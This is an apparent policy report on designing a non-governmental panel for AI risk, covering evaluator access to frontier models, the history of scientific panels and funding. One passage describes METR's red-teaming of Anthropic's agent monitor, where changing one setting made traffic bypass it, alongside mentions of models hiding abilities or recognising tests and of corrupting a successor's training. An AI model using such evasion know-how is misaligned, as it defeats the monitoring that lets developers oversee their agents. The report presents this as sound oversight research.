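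American states have started to pass laws on outside scrutiny of AI, but these mostly cover auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets expert bodies earn official status as AI verifiers, and Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. A panel could perhaps apply for the Californian status, but the law doesn't require any developer to give verifiers access. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months.

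Kalkar and colleagues think these laws focus too much on frontier models and catastrophe, and would prefer that verifiers examine AI where people use it, such as in hiring. The laws' focus is useful to a panel on catastrophic risk, but the delay is a problem because a report published in 2027 can't draw on an Illinois audit done in 2028.

Other dangerous industries are inspected much more closely than AI. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federally inspected US slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals without an inspector present. But those inspectors work for the government. Laws that require companies to give access usually give it to officials, and outside experts then learn what the officials choose to publish.

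### What each level of access to a model can answer

For now, outsiders need the developer's agreement to examine more than the public product, and how much they learn depends on how much access the developer grants. The table lists five levels of access, from shallowest to deepest, with a risk question that each can help answer.

| Access | What an outsider can do | A question it can help answer | What stays hidden |
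|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Put questions and tasks to the released product | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help past the safeguards? | What the model could do without safeguards, and everything before release |
| Unfiltered model | Test a version that doesn't refuse, and sometimes read its written reasoning | How much could the model help someone make a weapon or attack a network? | Abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out |
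| Internal weights | Inspect and alter the numbers and signals inside the model | Is the model hiding an ability, or does it recognise a test? | How it came to behave that way |
| Training records | Examine the data, the rewards and earlier versions | Did training reward cheating or deception? | How the company uses the finished model |
| Internal deployment | Examine agents, monitors and permissions on the company's own systems | Could an agent inside the company do harm unnoticed? | Whatever the agreement excludes |

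Anyone can use a model through its public interface, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need developers' permission to carry out risk assessments. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a legal "safe harbor", a promise that a company would not punish people who test its models in good faith. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, however, lists two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that METR tested without the company's involvement. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, outsiders can also examine the inside of those models, but they still can't see the training records.

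When testers ask a public product for help with a biological weapon, a refusal is ambiguous, because the model may be unable to help or may be able to help but refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testing an unfiltered version, which developers call "helpful-only", removes most of this ambiguity. It also shows roughly what someone would have after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. For questions about misuse, access to this version is probably the most valuable step in the table.

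Asking a model questions is still a weak way to detect rare behaviour. If an evaluator runs a test *n* times and never sees the dangerous behaviour, she can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If a company ran such an agent 100,000 times a day, it could misbehave 300 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

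Partial access to a model's internals can improve on simply counting its responses. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate how likely some rare responses are without waiting for one to appear. If the developer also lets her train the model further on her own data, she may bring out an ability that prompting missed. With the full weights, she can look for internal patterns connected with lying or recognising a test. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results. That seems right, but researchers are still learning to interpret such patterns, so a panel should be wary of anyone who claims to know a model's intentions from its weights.

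*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to internals, training data and companies' own test results as "currently highly limited", with most evaluators able only to query the model. Evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but will struggle to design a new one or find out why an old one failed.

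Companies can fill some gaps by making statements instead of showing documents. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is some evidence, since a false one would embarrass the company if discovered, but outsiders cannot check it.

None of this testing covers what a model does before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage inside its developer, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo, a non-profit turned company that tests models for deception, has been preparing to evaluate models inside developers itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The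 conclusion is still hard to avoid, because the agents in that incident were working inside OpenAI's own tests.

METR showed in March 2026 that outside experts can find security flaws when a company gives them internal access. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. For example, the monitor watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and changing a single setting removed the label, so the traffic bypassed the monitor completely. Questioning the public model would not have uncovered this. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, describes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring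 of its own agents, which two researchers found during three weeks of testing with deep access.

### Whether government institutes see more

A government institute has less of an advantage in getting such access than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same as Apollo. The first outsider to work inside a frontier developer in the way just described came from METR, a private non-profit.

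Government testers have sometimes seen more of the safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described working with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies said they had given officials unreleased versions of their safeguards and models with protections removed, and that officials had found ways around the safeguards, which the companies then fixed. Companies have good reason to share this information more freely with officials, since criminals could use a leaked list of working attacks.

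The bigger difference between governments and outside panels is what governments already know. Judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear warhead is correct requires knowing the right answer, and most people who know it hold security clearances. Anthropic worked with the US agency that maintains the country's warheads for this reason. Officials may also have intelligence about which groups are trying to misuse AI. A non-governmental panel could estimate how much a model helps a student with general biology, but for some of the most dangerous questions it would have to rely on a government's assessment.

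A government institute can withhold a worrying test result for security reasons or to protect a company the government favours, and the public may never learn that the test took place. METR and similar private evaluators at least exist to publish their findings. Little of the knowledge needed to assess loss of control is classified, so a good private evaluator with inside access is probably as well informed about that risk as an official.

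### What companies ask in return

Developers have recently offered outsiders much more. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

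In exchange for this access, evaluators agree to keep some of what they learn secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are sensible, but they fit badly with the way a panel works. If a METR researcher joined a panel of 40, she could not tell the other members what she had seen, so they could not weigh that evidence. She might also struggle to argue for a conclusion without revealing her reasons.

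Companies also want to read drafts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a developer should be able to remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator keep control of the text and tell readers when a deletion affects the conclusions. These are good rules, but the exception for commercially sensitive material is a weakness. Almost any serious safety failing at an AI company is bad for business, so the company could easily argue that the exception applies. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already arisen.

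Some agreements may allow the company to stop publication. Charnock and colleagues describe an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings but require it to disclose the assessment's existence, purpose and dates. If METR spent three weeks at a company and then published nothing, readers would draw conclusions about why, and those conclusions might be unfair. But without the clause, a cautious company might refuse to let METR in.

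Even a cooperative company can limit what evaluators find. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, four more than planned. To its credit, OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so that the evaluators could fix gaps in earlier drafts. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account is far better than anything they could have written without access, but it is still incomplete in ways that matter for judging whether the same thing could happen again.

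Working inside a company can also affect both the evaluator and the employees. Employees may speak more carefully around an evaluator, or move an awkward discussion to a channel she can't see. The evaluator may come to like her hosts, or hope for a job with them. Nuclear and banking regulators deal with this by rotating inspectors and making them wait before they can join a firm they have inspected. AI evaluators could adopt both rules, but so few people are qualified that there would soon be no one new to rotate in.

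METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies it assesses, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Even without funding to withdraw, a developer could punish a harsh report by being slow to answer emails about its next model.

A developer that grants access voluntarily is more likely to invite evaluators when it expects a good result, so published assessments may give too favourable a picture of the industry even if every one is honest. Continuous access, which Amodei has promised METR, reduces this problem because the company no longer chooses when to let evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the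 findings.

A panel could avoid all these restrictions by signing no agreements and relying on what evaluators publish. It would then be free to criticise every company, including those that give outsiders no access. But it would have the same gaps in its information as the evaluators, and would not always know where they were. When nuclear analysts lost track of China's civilian plutonium after 2016, they at least knew that the reports had stopped. A panel may go on treating an old assessment as current if a company withdraws access and the contract forbids the evaluator to mention it.

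## Do governments act on what non-governmental panels say?

Governments have seldom done what non-governmental panels recommended, but several times they have set up an official panel on the same subject. This is the clearest success non-governmental panels have had. AI already has official panels, so a new non-governmental one would have to influence governments in some other way, most likely by producing evidence and proposals that regulators and official assessors reuse.

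### What an assessment needs before anyone uses it

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, give the standard explanation of why officials use some assessments and ignore others. A later paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the idea famous. An assessment needs three qualities in the eyes of its audience:

- Salience means that it bears on a choice the audience actually faces and arrives in time for it.
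- Credibility means that it seems scientifically sound and comes from people the audience trusts.
- Legitimacy means that the process seems fair and took the audience's interests and circumstances into account.

An assessment has to reach a minimum on all three qualities, so excellent science can't make up for a process that much of the world thinks is rigged. Improving one quality can also damage another. For example, scientists who consult officials about which questions to address will probably write something more useful, but they may look less independent.

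The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s lacked salience. It was written for the governments that had joined the UN biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and, according to Cash and colleagues, largely ignored the assessment.

A non-governmental panel on AI would probably do best on credibility. Legitimacy would be harder to establish, at least with governments that had no say in choosing the experts. Salience would depend on the panel correctly predicting what officials will have to decide next.

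The account's weakness is that it's easy to apply in hindsight, because one can nearly always find a quality that an ignored report lacked. Cash and colleagues drew their evidence from water management, farm research, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, where many users wanted the information but had trouble getting it in a usable form. A government that dislikes a finding has a different problem, and may complain about the process because it can't fault the science.

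### Six efforts and what followed them

| Scientific effort | Began | Official panel that followed | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | 1986 | IPCC | 1988 |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | 2001 | Biodiversity panel (IPBES) | 2012 |
| IPCP | 2008 | Panel on chemicals, waste and pollution | 2025 |
| IPFM | 2006 | None | |
| IPSP | 2014 | None | |
| IPIE | 2023 | None | |

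The Advisory Group and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment were only loosely non-governmental. UN agencies chose most of the Group's members, and the Assessment worked closely with international conventions. Both are still useful cases because scientists ran them without government delegates approving the text.

### How climate scientists lost control of the subject

In October 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, each speaking only for themselves. They concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They also asked scientists and policymakers to start working together on responses. In July 1986 the UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two of its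 six members.

Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes a group that had excellent scientists but no budget and no specific list of topics. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and later chaired the IPCC, said it had "no money and no muscle". It didn't have to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of those organisations.

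Eventually another member raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that science could support a single limit for the whole world, and notes that calling any level of warming tolerable is a value judgement. A participant later wrote for the Environmental Defense Fund that the group's main accomplishment was perhaps to give "official auspices" to a more activist set of experts.

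By then the United States had asked for something else. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty and had written to the US Secretary of State to urge action. American agencies disagreed about how to reply. The Energy Department objected to relying on the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry played a part, since the department was running its own climate assessment and competing for some of the same scientists.

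The agencies settled on an intergovernmental assessment, which gave each of them something:

- The Energy Department got the official experts it had asked for.
- The White House, which opposed costly action, got more time.
- The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency got a step towards a treaty.

The US government also didn't want Tolba to run climate policy the way he had run the negotiations on the ozone layer. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin thinks the US likely made its proposal partly because it wanted more control over decisions about climate action. According to Hannah Hughes, the political scientist Peter Haas takes a harsher view and sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to gain control over the scientists.

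There were also respectable reasons for the change. Bolin told a sceptical colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, didn't trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. Most of the experts at Villach came from rich countries. The Advisory Group last met in 1990. The IPCC's first report came out that year and quickly overshadowed the published results of the 1987 workshops.

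### Who deserves the credit

The World Meteorological Organization's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body by June 1987, months before those workshops and a year before the Toronto climate conference of June 1988. Agrawala concludes that neither the workshops nor the conference had any role in the decision, although both may have increased interest in the new panel, the IPCC. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who took part in the workshops, wrote in 1989 that they had provided a basis for the Toronto conference, which in turn gave impetus to the IPCC, but the dates don't fit that account.

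The Villach meeting of 1985 has a much better claim to have influenced governments. Tolba acted on it, and American officials argued about his letter before they proposed the intergovernmental body that became the IPCC. But the scientists at Villach had recommended work on policies, and the White House accepted a new panel partly because it would postpone such policies. Any account that treats the IPCC as a response to the Villach findings should include that delay.

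Most claims of influence rest on weaker evidence than this. Officials often use a finding without citing it, or cite a report to support a decision they have already made. Several groups usually push for the same thing at once, and each remembers its own part best. Panels also have a reason to claim influence, because they need to impress their funders. Few cases meet a sensible minimum standard, which is that the panel's work came before the decision, the people who decided had read it, and they weren't going to do the same thing anyway.

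### Seventeen years to a chemicals panel

The International Panel on Chemical Pollution (IPCP), a network scientists founded in 2008, openly campaigned for governments to create an official panel. Its 2019 study, *Strengthening the Science-Policy Interface in International Chemicals Governance* (Wang, Summerson and colleagues), examined the gaps in scientific advice on chemicals. In February 2021, the Food Packaging Forum reported that IPCP scientists had called in the journal *Science* for a global body. The network also collected signatures, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The world needs an intergovernmental panel on chemicals and waste management*.

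In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed that there should be such a panel. Governments then negotiated for three years, missed their end-of-2024 deadline, and established the panel in Punta del Este, Uruguay, on 20 June 2025. Pavoncello, Marzeddu and colleagues write in *From Launch to Legacy* that 98 governments were among its founders and that IPCP's white papers informed its establishment.

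IPCP seems to have helped bring the panel about, but others pushed for it too. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), written by two representatives of the Royal Society of Chemistry, describes the society's own long campaign for a panel. It also reports that Viveka Bohn, a Swedish ambassador, had identified the lack of scientific advice in 2005, three years before IPCP existed. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, presented governments with a report on the options in 2020. Without IPCP, the panel might have come later or been weaker, but it seems very likely that it would still have been created.

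What the campaigners got was a body that governments control. Even the founding text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), left disputed wording on the panel's objectives, including whether to mention protecting human health and the environment. The first full meeting, in Geneva in February 2026, went badly. More than 700 people attended, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records that they completed none of the expected work:

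- Delegates agreed on 12 of the 50 rules of procedure in their second reading, and so never formally adopted an agenda.
- They did not agree to set up a trust fund, which the panel needs in order to receive money.
- They could not settle when or where to meet next.

Governments from several regions, with Russia and Saudi Arabia prominent among them, opposed a proposal to let other decisions go ahead by using the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week.

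In *A Call to Action* (Diamond, Sigmund and colleagues, 2026), published just before that meeting, IPCP's vice-chair and other scientists urged independent scientists to take part and acknowledged that governments will "drive the workplan". IPCP scientists, who could once study any chemical they liked, will now need a government's nomination to sit on the expert committee that recommends what the official panel studies.

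### The biodiversity panel

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, in which more than 1,300 experts examined what people get from nature and how fast they are damaging it, did much better than the Global Biodiversity Assessment had a decade earlier. It had a clearer audience from the start. Its own history traces it to both scientists and policymakers. By the mid-1990s, people working on the UN conventions on biodiversity and desertification had realised they weren't getting the assessments they needed from existing arrangements.

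Hrabanski and Pesche, in *From the GBA to the IPBES*, treat the Global Biodiversity Assessment, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, IPBES, as three milestones in the field. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment showed that scientists could carry out such an assessment, and many of them afterwards called for an "IPCC for biodiversity". Ninety-four countries set up IPBES in 2012, seven years after the assessment's main findings were published.

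But French President Jacques Chirac had called for something similar at a Paris conference in January 2005, two months before those findings came out. The biodiversity conventions also wanted better scientific support. As with chemicals, scientists strengthened a case that some officials were already making.

### When no government wants the answer

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) has not achieved its central aim, a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It published a draft treaty in 2009, but governments have still not begun negotiations. The talks would take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and Pakistan has long blocked them from starting.

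The MacArthur Foundation, IPFM's first funder, paid for an outside evaluation of its wider nuclear programme. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) covers 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, made to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. MacArthur hoped for a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated deal on weapon-usable material by 2030. The evaluators found no clear path from the funded work to either goal. They wrote that progress on the treaty had stalled and that it was unclear whether the grantees were well placed to address the reasons.

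Grantees had more success with narrower national decisions. The evaluators credit them with helping to close a plutonium fuel project in South Carolina and to secure American funding for research on submarine fuel that couldn't be used in a bomb. The evaluators also list progress on Japan's surplus plutonium and on long-term storage in Finland. Frank von Hippel, one of IPFM's founding leaders, had argued for both American decisions for years, but the evaluation covers the grantees together, so these results can't simply be credited to IPFM.

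It would be unfair to blame IPFM's analysis for the lack of a treaty. During the years the evaluation covered, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and a major missile treaty with Russia. Experts can tell governments how to verify a ban on production, but this doesn't help much if a government wants to keep producing. ORS Impact found that grantees did best when officials were already considering a decision, as one would expect from the account of salience.

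The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP) did not write its 2018 report to inform a particular decision. The three volumes covered topics ranging from inequality to religion, and addressed social movements, organisations and citizens as well as politicians. They offered ministers many ideas but no obvious reason to act on any of them immediately. Academics cite the chapters, but no well-known law, treaty or institution traces back to them.

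The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) says it helped put information integrity, roughly the accuracy and reliability of what the public reads and hears, on the agenda of the UN climate summits. IPIE published a review of research on climate misinformation in June 2025, and several governments signed a declaration on the subject at the summit in Brazil that November. But Brazil, the UN and UNESCO had already launched a joint initiative on climate information in November 2024, so IPIE is unlikely to have given the negotiators the idea, though it may well have given them useful evidence.

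Scientists can also influence a leader without any official process. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to him to act. This is weak evidence that the models caused him to act, because he was looking back after many years and had strong economic reasons to want fewer weapons. Searching laws for citations would not reveal this kind of influence. The UN General Assembly voted to create an official panel on the effects of nuclear war only in December 2024, almost 40 years after the SCOPE-ENUWAR volumes.

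### Can the pattern repeat for AI?

In the three cases with a successor, scientists worked on the subject before governments had an official panel for it. That isn't the situation with AI. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site from before the Paris summit of February 2025, suggests the release of ChatGPT, among other events, as AI's equivalent of the Villach meeting. The first of the Villach meetings was in 1980, and the IPCC began eight years later. The UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report one year after ChatGPT appeared.

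Some subjects become political sooner than others, which leaves scientists less time to assess them first. A US National Academies comparison of eight global assessments shows that several scientific assessments of the ozone layer preceded the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and that governments set up standing panels only afterwards. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that the low-key approach of the early ozone assessments couldn't work again because "climate change was born in politics". AI is in the same position as climate change, since the United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China before ChatGPT came out.

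A new panel could still hope to be succeeded by a narrower official body, such as one for military AI, which the UN Panel may not cover. It could also push the existing bodies to change, for example by publishing the probabilities they leave out until the omission becomes embarrassing. Both aims are reasonable, but the chemicals campaign took 17 years, which is too long for people worried about AI in the next few years.

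### What governments have done with the official AI assessments

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. This was a good result for the panel, particularly since American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it. However, more than 70 of the Assembly's 193 members abstained or didn't vote. The vote also came almost five months before the panel published anything, so governments were supporting its process and membership and had no findings to accept or reject.

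The American position had hardened by then. The resolution creating the panel had passed without a vote in August 2025, but when the members were appointed, the US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That same month, the United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although it had taken part in the interim edition.

These refusals matter more than their share of the vote, because most of the leading frontier developers are American companies. If the US government ignores an assessment, governments that accept it can do less about the most capable models. A non-governmental panel might have a slight advantage here, because American officials who object to giving the UN authority over AI could not use that objection as an excuse to ignore a group of professors with no authority. But the panel's lack of authority would not give those officials a reason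 to listen to it.

State and European lawmakers have been more receptive. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, drawing on the International AI Safety Report among many other sources. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, followed in September 2025, and its opening section credits the group with recommending sound principles. The link between the group's advice and the law is very clear. But the governor had asked for that advice, so the case is direct evidence only for the influence of official commissions, and indirect evidence for that of other panels.

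The European Union gives its own scientific panel a role in enforcement. Under the AI Act, the panel can send regulators a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, and the European Commission may then investigate. A non-governmental panel could send the same warning, but it would not count as a formal alert under the Act.

Influence is harder to trace in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its list of the most serious risks, which includes loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, closely resembles the Safety Report's. Bengio led the Safety Report and chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. He could have made his case in the drafting meetings, so the code might have looked the same without the report.

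### An unofficial idea that became law

The best example of unofficial influence on AI rules is a proposal from METR, a non-profit that isn't an assessment panel. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that a developer should state in advance which dangerous capabilities would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that month and thanked METR's staff for their help. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code asks its signatories to write one.

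METR deserves only part of the credit, since the British government had also pressed companies for such policies and Anthropic's staff did much of the work. Still, the idea went from a small non-profit into law in about two years. It was specific, and companies had tried it before legislators voted on it. It was also convenient for the companies, which got to write their own frameworks, and a stricter idea would probably have taken longer to become law.

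Both official AI bodies avoid recommending particular policies, so neither could have proposed this, but a non-governmental panel could. Its measurements could also reach governments less visibly, through the official reports, as METR's and Epoch AI's already do.

### Does it help to involve governments?

The best argument for involving governments is that their officials learn by taking part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental design had educated many bureaucrats and made them more willing to negotiate. He thought this was key to the convention's signing in 1992. The developing countries that Oweke represented made a related argument when they asked for governments to guide the UN Panel.

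Haas and a colleague, quoted by Skodvin, have argued the reverse, that science has more potential influence the more independent it is from policy. The early history of the IPCC gives some support to this view. The United States chaired the working group on responses to climate change for the first two years and reportedly used it to show that further action wasn't urgent. Many people have also seen the IPCC's summaries as politically negotiated, which Agrawala thinks has at times damaged their credibility. Skodvin views the working group more favorably, because it gave governments a place to argue about policy when no other forum existed, which may have kept the argument away from the scientists.

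Taking part in a panel doesn't bind a government for long, either. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international bodies, including IPBES and the IPCC, which American officials had largely designed.

On balance, the record supports Ripert's view. The Advisory Group was independent but had no audience, while the IPCC's reports became the common starting point for climate negotiations. But the benefit he described came from officials spending years commenting on drafts and agreeing on summaries, and the official AI bodies ask far less of governments. Delegates didn't learn anything about loss of control by voting for the UN Panel in February. A non-governmental panel might teach officials more if it regularly briefed the same few dozen of them and asked them beforehand what they expected to decide.

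## How long do such panels last?

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) has published since 2006 and has so far kept going after its first funder left, but few non-governmental panels have done anything similar. Several produced one large report and then stopped or paused. Governments have kept some scientific bodies going for much longer, but they have also renamed two AI safety institutes and changed their purposes within two years of creating them.

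A panel can survive as an organisation, keeping its name, its legal form and some of its people, even if it stops measuring the same thing in much the same way. Readers then cannot compare one year with the next, so a panel that survives by moving to new subjects gives little help to a minister who wants to know whether a danger is growing.

| Body | Active | Product | Can readers compare one year with the next? |
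|---|---|---|---|
| IPFM | Since 2006 | Annual estimates of uranium and plutonium stocks | Yes, if they watch the definitions |
| IPCP | Since 2008 | Separate studies, and a campaign for an official panel | No |
| IPSP | 2015 to 2018, and again from 2023 | One three-volume report, with shorter reports planned | No |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | 2001 to 2005 | One assessment | No |
| Global Energy Assessment | Published in 2012 | One assessment | No |
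| IPIE | Since 2023 | Reports on separate topics, and a repeated survey of experts | Only through the survey |

### Twenty years of the same numbers

The International Panel on Fissile Materials has kept up its shortest publication, a stock estimate of only a page or two, more regularly than its longest, the main report. The panel's *Archive* lists editions of the main report for 2010, 2011, 2013 and 2015, then none until 2022. The latest stock estimate, from June 2026, put the world's separated plutonium at about 570 tons at the start of 2025.

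The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also prints these numbers in its Yearbook, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the two plutonium totals differ because the organizations account for civilian material differently. Someone who took one year's figure from the panel's website and the next year's from the Yearbook could mistake that difference for a change in the amount of plutonium.

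The panel has also survived a change of leaders. Frank von Hippel, who had led it from the start, and his Indian co-chair Ramamurti Rajaraman handed it over to three successors in January 2015. Physics Today's *A disarmament agenda* (2015) reports that the panel then had 29 members but ran on only about $500,000 a year.

### Why MacArthur left

In 2014 Julia Stasch, the new president of the MacArthur Foundation, began to replace its many programmes with a few time-limited "Big Bets". With its nuclear bet, the foundation aimed to end the production of weapon-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. At the end of 2020 it decided to leave the field, and it spent another $30 million on a closing programme.

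The MacArthur Foundation's official reason for winding down its nuclear security funding was the ORS Impact evaluation. Valerie Chang, the managing director, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that neither the investments nor outside events offered "a line of sight" to the main goal. The foundation had also changed presidents in 2019 and lost the head of its nuclear programme in 2020, so few senior people may have been left to argue for staying.

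Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it puzzling that the board didn't choose a more achievable nuclear goal. The association got a quarter of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, so it had an obvious interest, but the objection is a good one. Governments had failed to negotiate a treaty, and no group of physicists could have made them negotiate one. A panel can deliver everything it promised and still lose its funder because the change the funder wanted didn't happen in time.

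By its own estimate, MacArthur had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts the share nearer a third, about $15 million of $47 million a year. The estimates may cover different years, since Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur spent about $20 million a year from 2015, which would be 43% of Toma's total. On either estimate, a single decision by MacArthur's board removed a very large share of the field's philanthropic funding. AI safety is even more exposed to such a loss if Todd is right that one foundation provides over half of its philanthropic funding.

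Toma expected the gap to be only about $5 million a year, because another funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The early evidence is less dramatic. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers ten anchor organisations that the closing programme was meant to preserve. Nearly half had found some replacement money, but most of the ten worried about keeping up their work.

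Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosts IPFM, was one of the organisations MacArthur wanted to preserve. MacArthur gave it $2.8 million in 2018 and a final $1 million in 2022, partly to give it time to find other funders (MacArthur Foundation, *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs*). An older copy of the record, MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search*, lists the final grant as lasting two years, but the current one lists four. If the programme spread out its spending, some of the money may have lasted into 2026, and IPFM may only now be learning to manage without MacArthur's money.

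The other long-standing funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, has stayed. Its *Princeton University* lists two-year grants of core support to the programme in June 2024 and December 2025. It gives no amounts, and neither entry mentions IPFM, although entries from 2017 and 2021 did. Core support can pay for anything the programme does, so the omission is not evidence that the panel has lost its support, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the money reaches the panel.

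### Single exercises and a comeback

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment ended in 2005, having found that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 natural services it examined, such as fisheries and fresh water. IPBES, the official biodiversity panel, published the next assessment on that scale in 2019 and found declines in 14 of 18 categories of what nature provides. The two assessments used different categories, so readers can't tell from the results how much worse conditions became in those fourteen years.

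The Global Energy Assessment also had only one edition, a very large volume from 2012. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, coordinated and published it.

There is a good case for a panel that writes one report and then disbands. Busy scientists will often give a few years to a project that has an end, and organisers who don't need another grant have less reason to please a funder. Ecosystems and energy systems also change slowly enough for a thorough report to stay useful for years. But this model suits AI badly, because a single report on AI agents would be out of date in several months.

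The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), which had seemed to be another one-off exercise after its 2018 report, formed a new council in 2023 and restarted its activities in spring 2024. Its *Work Programme 2024-2027* describes a plan to become permanent, with a secretariat of 12 to 14 people, an annual forum, an online database and a series of reports that would each take 6 to 18 months. The budget would rise from €1.5 million to €2.5 million over the period, and the panel was still looking for the money.

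That is several times what IPFM cost in 2015, for a much less clearly defined product. The new reports would cover subjects ranging from living wages to the future of cities, so none would update the 2018 volumes in a way that let readers measure change. Twelve people, some of whom worked on the first report, have kept the name and the general purpose. An idle network of professors costs almost nothing, so if the money doesn't come, they could probably pause again without closing.

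### Under political attack

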